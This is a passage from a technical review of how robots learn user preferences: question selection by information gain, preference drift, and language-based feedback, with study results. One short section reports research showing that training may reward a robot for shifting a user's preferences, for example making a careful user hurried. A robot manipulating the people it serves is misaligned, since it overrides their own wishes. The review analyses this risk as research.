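- **Bird photographs.** The background was misleading except when the bird was blurred. Accuracy on the hardest group of pictures rose from 67% with ordinary training to 73%, with marks on 10% of the pictures. Methods that knew the context of every picture did no better.
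- **A simulated car on a hill.** The policy needed its own previous action only where its speed readings were noisy. It scored −139.5 with marks on 10% of the data, against −170.4 for the best alternative.
- **Real driving data.** With marks on 20% of the annotated samples, the error in predicting a car's path fell by 5%, from 0.817 to 0.774.

The simplest alternative is to train a separate model for each context. Ghosal and colleagues show, in a simplified linear setting, why this wastes data. If a rare context supplies a fraction p of the data, their bound on the error in that context is larger for separate models by a factor that grows as 1/√p. If the cup is empty one day in ten, that factor is about 3. A model that shares data across contexts can also use the other nine days to estimate the user's preference about speed.

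A household robot's user can more easily say whether the laptop matters in a situation than which of two states better respects it. But a yes-or-no answer can't express that a full cup needs more clearance than a half-full one. The method was also built for problems with one right answer, and 10% of a large data set could be far more than one user would mark.

### Teaching a feature that the robot lacks

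Neither approach helps if the robot has no feature to adjust. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets the robot detect a missing feature from a user's corrections. When the user pushes the arm, the robot estimates β, and the estimate is low if no weighting of its known features makes the push look sensible. If the estimate falls below a set threshold, the robot asks the user to teach it a new feature.

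The user teaches the robot a new feature with *feature traces*. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, they hold the robot's hand above the laptop and lead it away until it is far enough. The feature's value should fall steadily along the trace, so every pair of points works as a comparison. A trace of 39 points, the average in one experiment, contains 741 pairs. Ten such traces supply over 7,000 comparisons, although neighbouring points add little new information. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero and then reinterprets the user's original push.

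In a user study, 12 people taught three features in simulation with ten traces each. The learned features were much closer to an expert's than to random ones, and rewards built on them were more accurate than rewards learned from expert demonstrations. However, all participants had technical backgrounds and were told which features to teach. A user whose complaint is that the robot makes them uncomfortable may not know where to start a trace.

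A low β is also ambiguous. It can mean that the user makes many mistakes and the robot should trust them less, as it did earlier, or that the robot is missing a feature and should ask the user to teach it. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) develops the method further but keeps the same threshold rule, so a robot that follows it could ask a careless user to teach a feature that doesn't exist. Recreating the same scene would usually distinguish the two cases, because someone who is protecting their phone will push the arm the same way again.

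Designers could try to avoid the problem by giving the robot a long list of features from the start, perhaps with suggestions from a language model, but recent results are mixed on how safe that is. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), which used simulated users, missing features did more harm than superfluous ones. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people corrected a robot arm over five stages, and the competing methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. The paper's own method, which can edit its features, kept its performance. A few extra features are probably harmless, but a robot that keeps adding them for months also needs a way to remove them.

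### Preferences that drift

Preferences can change even when the surroundings stay the same, because people get used to robots. In 2021, *More Than a Feeling* found that people let a robot come closer over time, although the sample was small. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, a pilot study of a powered exoskeleton, people found walking more comfortable and natural in the last trial than in the first, whichever walking pattern the device used. A robot that tries settings one after another could easily attribute that improvement to the last setting. Repeating the first setting at the end would reveal the mistake.

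A robot can follow slow drift in a user's preferences by giving old answers less weight. Kim, Lee and colleagues propose such a learning rule in *Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization*. In a simple version, each new answer multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.95. The total weight never exceeds that of 20 new answers, and after a sudden change of preference it takes 14 new answers to outweigh the old ones. With a factor of 0.8 it takes only four, but the estimate rests on the equivalent of five answers, which is very few if the user often errs.

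Forgetting old answers works poorly when a situation recurs. If the cup is empty every tenth day, and the robot asks one question a day and multiplies the weight of older answers by 0.95 each day, the empty-cup answers never make up more than about an eighth of the total weight. The robot keeps relearning the full-cup preference and never learns the empty-cup one. *Learning What Matters Now* combines the two ideas by treating preference weights as hidden quantities that shift with context. The agent updates its belief about them from recent events and adapts its policy to that belief.

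The timing of the robot's questions also matters. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a robot that asks for a user's favourite drink, stores "herbal tea", and keeps serving it after the favourite has become coffee. The robot asks only when it is unsure, so it doesn't ask again once it has stored an answer. Feedback after the drink arrives corrects the error. A change is easiest to handle when the user announces it. In *CarryOn* (2026), a real robot arm makes sandwiches according to a dietary preference that the user stated in one conversation and may revise in another.

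Unannounced drift looks much like noise. In a study outside robotics, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) found that simple models predicted people less well when their answers were unstable, and less well as time passed. Repeating questions after a short and a long interval can help tell drift from noise. A careful user at β = 10 gives the same answer about paths A and B 81% of the time if asked twice on one day. If they have become a hurried user a month later, their new answer will match the old one only 14% of the time, whereas with noise alone it would still match 81% of the time.

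Some people like variety. *Adaptive interaction of persistent robots to user temporal preferences* (Baraka and Veloso, 2015) models users who get bored or enjoy surprises. For them, the best choice depends on what the robot did last time, so the robot shouldn't always repeat their favourite.

The robot can also cause a person's preferences to drift. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), a robot whose model allowed for a simulated person changing their mind worked harder early on to shift them toward its own way of doing things, and then needed to help less. Real people are less predictable, and user studies in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) suggest that methods that assume people always react the same way work for a handful of interactions and then fail as people adapt.

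*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalises this with a family of reward functions R_θ in which the robot's actions can change θ. It shows that existing training methods may reward questionable influence. In the cup example, the best path scores 0.69 for a careful user and 0.72 for a hurried one, so a robot that maximises the user's current score gains 0.03 by making a careful user hurried. Scoring paths by the user's original weights removes that incentive, but the robot will then keep taking the slow path even if the user has sincerely become more relaxed about the laptop.

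## Which questions tell the robot most?

A robot that must learn a user's preferences in several situations, and detect when they change, can easily need more answers than the user is willing to give. It can ask fewer questions if it chooses each one based on how much the answer is likely to reveal.

### What an answer is worth

The usual measure is *expected information gain*, the amount of uncertainty about the user's preference that the robot expects one answer to remove. Entropy, written H, expresses uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The expected information gain of a question is

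H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w).

H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say. The amount subtracted is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the user's weights w, so it comes entirely from the user's own errors. For paths A and B, with careful and hurried users equally likely, this gives the 0.012 and 0.62 bits mentioned at the start:

| Uncertainty in bits | β = 1 | β = 10 |
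|---|---|---|
| About the answer | 0.9996 | 0.997 |
| About the answer, if the user is careful | 0.992 | 0.497 |
| About the answer, if the user is hurried | 0.983 | 0.256 |
| **Expected information gain** | **0.012** | **0.62** |

The robot is equally unsure of the answer in both cases. At β = 10 most of that uncertainty is about the user's preference, while at β = 1 nearly all of it is noise. The noisy user would have to give at least 51 answers to tell the robot as much as the reliable user does in one. Repeating this same question would take more, about ninety answers as given earlier, because each new answer partly confirms what the previous ones showed.

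### When the robot assumes the wrong β

A robot needs a value of β to calculate information gain, and a wrong value can make a poor question look like the best one. Suppose the robot can ask about paths A and B or about two new paths, D and E. Path D is slow and stays very far from the laptop (1.0, 0.2), while path E crosses directly over the laptop at medium speed (0.0, 0.6).

| Question | Information at β = 1 | Information at β = 10 |
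|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.012 bits | 0.62 bits |
| D or E | 0.014 bits | 0.26 bits |

A robot that assumes β = 1 will ask about D and E. If the user's true β is 10, the robot gets less than half the information it could have had. The careful user strongly prefers D, but the hurried user can hardly choose, scoring D at 0.44 and E at 0.42. At β = 1 everyone's answers are nearly random, so this indecision doesn't make the question less informative. The robot picks D and E because the two users' score gaps are further apart for that pair.

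Overestimating β causes a different problem, which is that the robot stops noticing when a question is hard. (β also affects whether a comparison or a demonstration is worth more, as described earlier.)

### Questions that people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. If people never made mistakes, asking whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1 would halve the range, but this question is as hard to answer as the earlier one about merging speeds.

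Suppose a user's reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from their ideal speed, and β = 1. Asking the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s gives the robot 0.007 bits of information, while asking them to choose between 2.5 and 7.5 m/s gives it 0.74 bits. Both questions test whether the ideal speed is above or below 5 m/s, but most people can answer only the second reliably. A robot that assumed β = 100 would expect 0.998 bits from each question and have no reason to prefer the easier one.

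Information gain favours easy questions without any extra rule because it subtracts the user's own uncertainty. *Volume removal*, the older measure used in the driving study by Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, doesn't favour them. It scores a question by how much of the robot's belief the answer should eliminate. For two options, this score depends only on how evenly the robot expects the answers to split. Paths A and B score 0.498 at β = 10. Showing path A twice scores 0.5, the highest possible value, although the answer would reveal nothing.

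Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options always maximises volume removal. They conclude that the method works in practice only because the search for the best question tends to get stuck on other, more useful ones. In their simulations, a robot that used information gain learned faster. Users also found its questions easier, both in simulation and with a real Fetch robot.

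However, in the Boltzmann model a larger score gap always makes the choice easier, which may overstate how well people can compare very different options. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a response model in which people also give low-confidence answers when two options have almost nothing in common. A user might find it easy to compare two speeds along the same path, but hard to compare a slow path on the left with a fast one on the right that also tilts the cup. The best questions probably offer options that differ clearly in only one or two respects.

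The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and prove that the robot should stop once even the best question's penalty exceeds its gain. With a penalty of 0.05 bits, a robot with only the cup question would ask it at β = 10 but never at β = 1. The penalty can reflect how long an answer takes or how repetitive the questions have become, but the designer still has to decide how many bits to subtract for each minute of the user's time.

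### Questions from competing hypotheses

To find a good question, the robot has to have good pairs of paths to choose from. Many systems pick from a stock of random motions, and most random motions make poor questions because nobody would want either option. *CRED*, which Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, developed, builds its options from the robot's current hypotheses about the user:

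1. The program draws many weight vectors from the robot's belief and keeps a few that differ as much as possible.
2. For each of these, it plans the path that would be best if those weights were the user's true ones.
3. It calculates the information gain for every pair of these paths and keeps the best pair.
4. It repeats this in other simulated environments, for example with the objects on a table rearranged. A search method called Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to decide which environment to try next.
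5. The user sees the best pair from the best environment.

In the cup example, steps 1 and 2 would produce one path that suits a careful user and one that suits a hurried user. The environment matters because if the laptop were in the far corner of the table, both users would accept the direct path and the robot couldn't tell them apart. They would disagree if the laptop were in the middle of that path.

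Tung and colleagues tested CRED on a simulated lunar lander, a robot arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and a delivery robot that chose between streets with different surfaces. They simulated ten users, each with different weights, and measured the correlation between true and learned rewards, where 1 is perfect. CRED passed 0.95 within four questions for the lander and ten for the robot arm. Street navigation took longer and ended at 0.91. Removing either the competing hypotheses or the environment search made learning slower or less accurate. In navigation, though, random motions in random environments did about as well as CRED.

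In the user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The researchers told them to prefer no coffee above electronics and no delivery routes on asphalt.

| Median result | CRED | Random motions and environments | Best guess with variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
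| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The last method plans for the average of the robot's belief and adds random changes. All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except its lead over random motions in table accuracy. Six answers is very few for results this good. The navigation result suggests that random motions did well in simulation partly because simulated users don't find odd-looking paths confusing.

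The study does not show how well CRED works with people's own preferences, which may be less clear than an instruction to avoid electronics. Rearranging the environment is also riskier with real preferences, because the situation can change how much a feature matters. An answer about a simulated table may not hold for the user's desk. Tung and colleagues also mention computing time as a limitation, since every environment requires a new set of planned paths.

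### Questions about what earlier teaching missed

CRED starts with no information about the user, but often the user has already demonstrated the task to the robot, some parts better than others. Someone showing the robot how to carry coffee may focus on the laptop and forget to keep the cup away from the person at the table. The robot may then conclude that distance from people doesn't matter and waste its first questions correcting that mistake.

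Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have the robot work out what the demonstrations failed to teach. It sorts the features into three groups, using an earlier method that looks at how each feature varies across the demonstrations and a language model that judges which features are irrelevant to the task. It then adjusts its belief before asking anything:

- It keeps what it learned about features that the user taught well.
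- It discards what it learned about features that the user neglected, so that any weight is possible.
- It sets the weights of irrelevant features, such as distance from an apple, close to zero.

Information gain then leads the robot to ask mostly about neglected features, because those are the ones it is uncertain about. The robot can also tell the user what to look at, with a message such as "The robot is uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop."

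The simulations used a robot arm that carried a utensil past a stove or coffee past a laptop. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the simulated user neglected one or two of the relevant ones. Merker and colleagues used the user's true reward to score the paths the robot rated best. Across all 20 combinations of task and neglected features, adjusting the belief improved this score by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with using the demonstrations as they were. The gain of "up to 30.8%" in the paper's summary is the largest in any single case. It occurred after four questions in the stove task, when the user had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

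These gains depend on a correct diagnosis. If the robot treats a feature the user taught well as neglected, it throws away good information and starts out worse.

Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task, with and without the adjusted belief and with and without explanations. Each person answered ten questions for each of two neglected features under each of the four conditions, or 80 in all. The adjustment and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, by about the same amount when used alone. Using both worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100. Adjusting the belief had no effect on workload.

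This was a favourable test because a simulated user gave the demonstrations, the robot knew exactly which features that user had neglected, and participants received a list of four goals instead of following their own preferences. Participants also didn't clearly prefer having explanations. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

That participant had found a weakness. Suppose the robot asks a hurried user to choose between paths A and B and tells them to focus on the laptop. They will say "A" because it is further from the laptop, even though they would rather have B. A careful user will also say "A". The robot needs to know how much speed the user would give up for clearance, but it learns only that clearance is good. In the simulations with one neglected feature, robots that gave explanations did well for the first few questions and then got worse.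 The weight on the named feature kept growing, and the cap on the total length of the weight vector forced the other weights to shrink. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's focus as the robot learns, but haven't tested this.

### Questions that show progress

A robot that chooses what to ask only by how much the answer would reveal can seem not to be learning, because the user may still see mediocre motions after answering twenty questions. As the robot becomes more certain of the user's weights, the most revealing pairs are those that its current estimate scores as equal, and the user would often like neither path.

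Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, address this with an algorithm called *CMA-ES-IG*. It builds on CMA-ES, a standard search method that gradually moves a cloud of candidate solutions towards better ones. Each candidate here is a list of numbers describing a robot behaviour. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws many candidates from the cloud.
2. It divides them into as many clusters as the number of behaviours the user will see, and shows the behaviour at the centre of each cluster.
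3. The user ranks these behaviours.
4. The program moves the cloud towards the behaviours that the user ranked highly and stretches it in promising directions. It also updates its belief about the user's weights.

Ordinary CMA-ES doesn't cluster its samples, so it often shows users behaviours that look almost the same. Showing the cluster centres makes the behaviours easier to tell apart, and moving the sampling distribution improves them over time.

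In simulation, 100 users each ranked four behaviours 30 times. The table shows how closely the estimated weights matched the true ones, averaged over all 30 rankings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Numbers describing each behaviour | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

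Information gain alone was more accurate when the descriptions were short, and CMA-ES-IG was more accurate when they were long. CMA-ES-IG showed users better behaviours at every length. Dennler and colleagues also tested four more realistic tasks, all with four-number descriptions, and report that CMA-ES-IG's accuracy was never more than 0.03 below that of the other methods. This seems inconsistent with their own averages for choosing a robot's voice, where CMA-ES-IG scored 0.80 and information gain scored 0.85.

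They also ran a study in which 14 people taught two robots. A robot arm learned to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot called Blossom learned to express happiness, sadness or anger. Participants ranked three behaviours at a time according to their own preferences.

| Average result | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot seemed to adapt (0–8) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
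| Easy to use (0–8) | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Preference for the method (0–2) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

People clearly preferred CMA-ES-IG, but it may not have learned their preferences more accurately. This study described each behaviour with four or six numbers, and participants ranked information gain last even though it was the more accurate method in simulations with descriptions of that length. If people feel that their answers have no effect, they may stop answering before they benefit from the greater accuracy. A designer could use information gain for the first few questions and then switch to showing better behaviours, though none of these studies tried that.

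### Learning without asking

A robot that works alongside someone can also learn from what that person does. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested *preference learning from implicit and explicit feedback* (PIE) on a pizza-making task, in which a robot arm passes ingredients and the person puts them on the pizza. The person may want the cheese on before the sauce, or no more than two ingredients on the counter at a time.

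PIE treats each of the person's actions as a choice among the actions available at that moment. If the sauce and the cheese are both within reach and the person picks up the cheese, the Boltzmann model makes "cheese first" more likely. The person can also press a button to approve or reject what the robot does. PIE combines both kinds of evidence to estimate one set of weights, with a separate β for each kind.

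This assumes that people want the robot to follow the same preferences they do, which is plausible for the order of toppings but not for everything. The people in the driving research mentioned at the start wanted a car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves, so they would mislead such a robot.

| Distance from the true weights (lower is better) | Buttons only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
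| 100 simulated collaborations, ten pizzas each | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 21 people, three pizzas each | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

Combining both had a large and statistically significant advantage in simulation. With real people the advantage was only a trend (p = 0.07), and the estimates were much further from the true weights. One likely reason is that the simulated person pressed a button after every step and was always right, whereas real people could stay silent. The real people also made fewer pizzas.

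Candon and colleagues also calculated how often the robot's actions would have gone against the person's preferences. With real people, this was 47% using only button presses, 33% using only the person's actions and 36% using both. Watching what people do therefore looks more useful than relying on button presses, but there is no good evidence yet that adding button presses improves the robot's behaviour.

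### Minutes and effort

The number of questions is a poor guide to how much a method asks of people, because some questions take much longer than others. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, measured this for judging whether words are positive or negative. They timed real people on three kinds of question and used simulated annotators to find out how many answers a program needed to reach 75% accuracy. Multiplying the two gives the total time:

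| Type of question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most extreme of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs by far the fewest answers, but picking one word takes slightly less time overall. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore choose questions by bits of information per second instead of per question. This cut the total time by more than 57% compared with labelling single words.

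Robot motions take longer to judge than words. Each handover in Dennler and colleagues' study lasted nine seconds, so watching the three options in one ranking took at least 27 seconds, and watching the options for 30 rankings would take over 13 minutes. Comparing two such motions takes at least 18 seconds. At that rate, the cup question yields about 2 bits a minute at β = 10 and 0.04 at β = 1.

People may also have to wait while the robot chooses its next question. For behaviours described by 32 numbers, maximising information gain took 6.3 seconds per question and CMA-ES-IG took about 5 milliseconds.

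The studies of CRED, CMA-ES-IG and targeted questions measured workload or ease of use but did not report how long people took to answer. Candon and colleagues' robot asked no questions, but their sessions still typically lasted 45 minutes, including a tutorial and a practice pizza.

Teaching a robot can also take physical effort. Merker and colleagues compared their participants, who answered questions, with 12 people from an earlier study who had taught a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand averaged 4 out of 100 for answering questions and 32 for moving the arm. Overall workload was also lower for questions, at 17 against 24, but that difference was not significant. Questions may therefore suit users who tire easily, although nobody in either group was selected for having a disability.

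### Which methods adapt to the user's reliability?

Of these methods, only PIE fits β to each person, and it doesn't choose any questions. Candon and colleagues assigned each participant a simple preference for the practice pizza, then estimated the participant's two β values from that pizza. In their simulations, a wrong β for the person's actions made the preference estimates worse, especially when the robot assumed 10 and the true value was 1. They didn't test whether the individual values helped with real people.

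CRED and CMA-ES-IG use the same β for everyone. Merker and colleagues vary β only between features. For every user, it is zero for any feature that the robot has told the user to ignore and has the same fixed value for the rest. CRED can partly allow for a noisy user, because it may learn a shorter weight vector, which has the same effect as a lower β. But the vector's length is capped, so CRED can't make the opposite adjustment for a user who is more reliable than the fixed β implies.

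Researchers who collect data from many people sometimes estimate a β for each person. A 2026 review of the statistics, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes methods that use these values to decide whom to ask. Many of these methods assume that a person's reliability is the same in every context. A household robot can't choose a more reliable owner to ask, but it could use β to decide which questions to ask its owner.

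To do so, the robot could treat β as another unknown and count information about it as part of a question's value. It would then sometimes ask questions whose answers seem obvious. Everyone in the cup example prefers path A to path C, which is slow and close to the laptop, so asking a user to choose between them yields only 0.05 bits about whether the user is careful or hurried at β = 10. But a careful user would wrongly pick C about 40% of the time at β = 1 and less than 2% at β = 10. If the robot already knows the user is careful, asking about A and C yields 0.19 bits about which β is right, compared with 0.11 for asking about A and B.

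## How far can language and pretrained models replace comparisons?

A sentence can give a robot more information than even a well-chosen comparison, which the user can only answer with "A" or "B". For example, a user who has watched a robot arm pass too close to a burner might say "keep away from the stove when it's hot". This specifies a feature (distance from the stove), a direction (farther is better) and a condition (the stove is hot). A robot that relied on comparisons would have to infer all three from the user's choices.

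Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) add in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* that the user's choice of topic is also informative, because a user who mentions the stove could have complained about anything else. Suppose a robot measures eight features and a user can ask for more or less of any one of them. If all 16 requests are equally likely, each carries four bits, as much as four perfect comparisons. But in the cup example, where the only likely requests are "further from the laptop" and "faster", a request carries at most one bit.

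Sentences can also express preferences that a simple weighted sum can't. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* gives the example of a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them.

Users usually leave out the amount when they state a preference in a sentence. The careful user and the hurried user could both sincerely say "keep the cup away from my laptop", so the robot would still have to ask about paths A and B.

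### From a sentence to a reward function

A robot has to take several steps to turn a sentence into behaviour, and each can go wrong:

| Step | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Record the words | "Keep away from the stove when it's hot" | Speech recognition misses "when it's hot" |
| Match them to measurements | Distance from the stove, stove temperature | The robot can't measure temperature |
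| Put numbers on vague words | At least 40 cm away, above 50 °C | The user meant 20 cm |
| Choose a form | A reward weight, a constraint or an if–then rule | The form is too weak or too strict |
| Decide where it applies | Every task near the stove | The user was only worried about a plastic bowl |

The form in which a preference is encoded affects what the robot does. If avoiding a hot stove is encoded as a reward weight, the robot will still pass close to the stove when the detour is long enough. A constraint forbids this, but may leave the robot with no path in a narrow kitchen. An if–then rule is easy for a person to check, but it doesn't cover situations that nobody thought of.

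Yang and colleagues' method produces a reward function:

1. Before the robot meets any users, the researchers collect pairs of motions with sentences that describe how the second motion differs from the first. Two neural networks learn to turn motions and sentences into lists of numbers, so that each sentence's numbers match the difference between its two motions.
2. A user watches one motion and types a correction. The program adds the sentence's numbers to the motion's numbers to describe an imaginary, improved motion.
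3. A reward network learns to score the imaginary motion above the one the user watched. It also learns to score it above the motions that other sentences would have produced.

Step 3 uses the Bradley–Terry model, so one sentence becomes several comparisons. The accuracy of these comparisons depends on the networks from step 1. On new pairs in two simulated environments, the networks got the direction of the difference right 85% and 83% of the time (chance is 50%). Their errors can add label noise even if the user says exactly what they mean. The method is also limited to objects that appeared in the data from step 1.

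### Early systems

Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, used a language model to learn where a person keeps things. The user gives a few examples, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. The model summarises these as a rule (light clothes in the drawer, dark clothes in the closet) and applies it to new objects. The researchers tested this on 96 scenarios that they had created, with 4 to 10 examples each:

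| What the model used | New objects in the right place |
|---|---|
| No examples | 45.6% |
| The examples, without a summary | 78.5% |
| Its own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

A real robot that used the model's summaries put 85.0% of objects in the right place. The last row of the table suggests that a clearly stated rule can help more than several examples, at least when the person knows what their rule is.

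Examples often fit more than one rule. The clothes above also fit "dark shirts in the closet, everything else in the drawer", and the two rules disagree about navy socks. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by asking the user questions. The robot watches a user put groceries into a fridge twice, and a language model writes five preferences that fit both demonstrations. The robot then asks the yes/no question with the highest expected information gain. It stops once it has a plan that does well under every preference that is still plausible.

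In 100 test cases with a simulated user, *APRICOT* found a preference equivalent to the true one 58% of the time, after an average of 2.15 questions. A language model that asked no questions did so 35% of the time. Two versions that let the language model run the questioning scored 43% and 39%, although they asked about four and eight questions respectively. Telling five equally likely candidate preferences apart takes about 2.3 yes/no answers, so *APRICOT* had little to gain from asking more. The method assumes that one of the five candidates is right. If none is, more questions about them won't help.

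In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) compared language with other kinds of feedback instead of combining them. They trained one policy for a robot that searches a house for an object. The policy takes weights for five objectives, such as speed, safety and thorough exploration, as input, so adapting it to a new user only requires estimating that user's weights. ChatGPT estimated them from one sentence. The table shows how closely the estimated weights matched weights chosen by experts, where 1 is a perfect match, and how often people preferred the resulting motion to one meant for a different situation.

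| Input | Match with experts' weights | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.61 | 60% |
| One demonstration | 0.71 | 56% |
| 50 comparisons of single motions | 0.36 | 55% |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.94 | 65% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.86 | 59% |

The results from the sentence are weaker than they seem. A robot that gave all five objectives equal weight would score at least 0.45 on the first measure, and 0.63 whenever the expert split the weight evenly between two objectives. Random guessing would score 50% on the second measure. But the user only had to supply one sentence, whereas each set of comparisons involved 100 motions.

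### Ten users with paralysis

Some of these results relied on simulated users, and none involved people who need a robot's help. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tested language feedback with ten adults with paralysis, whose average age was 45. They watched videos of a robot fetching objects in a kitchen and commented on it in their own words, in anything from 4 to 226 words. The researchers wanted to learn how fast the robot should move, how far away it should stay and how often it should announce what it was doing. Their system turns the comments into rules:

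1. A language model sorts the user's comments and background into categories that occupational therapists use, such as physical abilities, surroundings and habits.
2. For each phase of the task, it writes a default setting, any exceptions and the reasons for them. For example, the robot might keep a medium distance by default but a large one when it approaches the user's side, because the user felt unsafe there.
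3. It converts these preferences into decision trees made of yes/no questions, which a robot can follow.
4. It repeats the process ten times. A model from another company then picks the version with the fewest structural errors, such as a branch that leads nowhere. If every version has errors, a person reviews them.

Two experts checked step 3 by hand and found that the trees correctly included all 42 preferences, though with so few cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 7%. Mistakes are more likely in the first two steps, where the model interprets what the user meant. In pilot tests, skipping the therapists' categories led to severe logical errors, but the researchers didn't measure how much the categories help. Step 4 wouldn't catch a misunderstanding because it checks only the structure of the rules. A tree that gave a user less distance when they asked for more could still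 get a perfect score.

The study's evidence for accuracy is weaker than its figures make it look. Participants reviewed the rules made from their own comments and mostly found them appropriate. Three occupational therapists judged that the rules matched the users' wishes and avoided risks. But the reported 86.7% for users and 90.0% for therapists measure how often ratings were within one point of each other, so raters who all gave a rule 2 out of 5 would agree perfectly. The researchers also didn't compare the resulting behaviour with behaviour learned from the other methods they tested, partly because participants were too tired to finish the comparisons.

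### Is talking less work than comparing?

The same ten people also filled in a questionnaire and compared pairs of settings. The questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average and the spoken or typed comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. Participants had completed only about 41 of 153 comparisons when they reached the 30-minute limit. They rated language as less work than comparisons on every scale. They also found it less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, although it took longer. The paper reports average ratings but no significance tests.

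The comparison method was easy to beat because it used all 153 possible pairs of the 18 options. If a user never made mistakes, a knockout contest would find their favourite in 17 comparisons. At the same pace, that would take about 12 minutes, still twice as long as talking.

Yang and colleagues found a much smaller difference. Ten people taught a robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan, using 20 typed corrections and 20 comparisons. Each correction took 11.3% less time than a comparison. Users watched one motion instead of two for each correction, but typing probably took up most of the time this saved. Nine users found language time-efficient and one found comparisons time-efficient, but eight found comparisons convenient, against six for language. Language also led to significantly better ratings of what the robot had learned. However, the robot picked its comparisons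 at random, and better-chosen ones might have narrowed the gap.

The studies probably differ because users with paralysis could comment on the whole task at once, while Yang and colleagues' participants had to write a new sentence for every motion. Language seems to save the most time when people can state all their preferences at once. If the robot has only three known settings, a short form is even faster, but someone has to write a new form for each task.

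### Asking, remembering and correcting

Users soon get tired of repeating themselves, so a robot also needs to remember what they said. PAHF, the system in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, keeps separate short notes for each user. When a request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks one question before acting. If the user corrects it afterwards, it rewrites the most similar note or adds a new one. A correction can include a condition, such as "I prefer tea when I am sleepy", so the robot can learn an exception without losing the general rule.

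In the robot tasks, PAHF chose which object to bring or where to put something. Language models simulated 40 users with deliberately unusual preferences. PAHF started with no notes, learned from each user, and was then tested without feedback. The researchers then reversed the reasoning behind each user's preferences, let PAHF learn again, and repeated the test.

| Version | Success with original preferences | Success after preferences changed |
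|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the version that only asked questions did worse than the one with no notes. Like the robot that kept serving herbal tea, it rarely asked again once it had stored an answer. Adding questions to corrections made little difference in these tests. The questions mainly reduced the robot's mistakes while it was getting to know a new user.

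The paper also derives a limit on mistakes. Suppose a user makes T requests, of which a fraction γ are ambiguous, and changes their preferences K times. If the robot asks k questions with m possible answers before each ambiguous task, it should make at most about

K + γ·T·m^(−k)

mistakes. With 100 requests, 30% of them ambiguous, two changes of preference and one four-way question each time, that is 9.5 mistakes. A second question would reduce it to 3.9.

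This assumes that users always answer truthfully and correct every mistake accurately, which in the earlier terms means treating β as infinite. If a user names the wrong shelf by accident, PAHF may overwrite a correct note and then act confidently on the wrong one. The paper acknowledges that PAHF doesn't handle mistaken feedback. Since people seem to err on about a fifth of comparisons, a test with simulated users who sometimes misspeak would be more informative than another test with truthful ones.

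### How good is the first guess?

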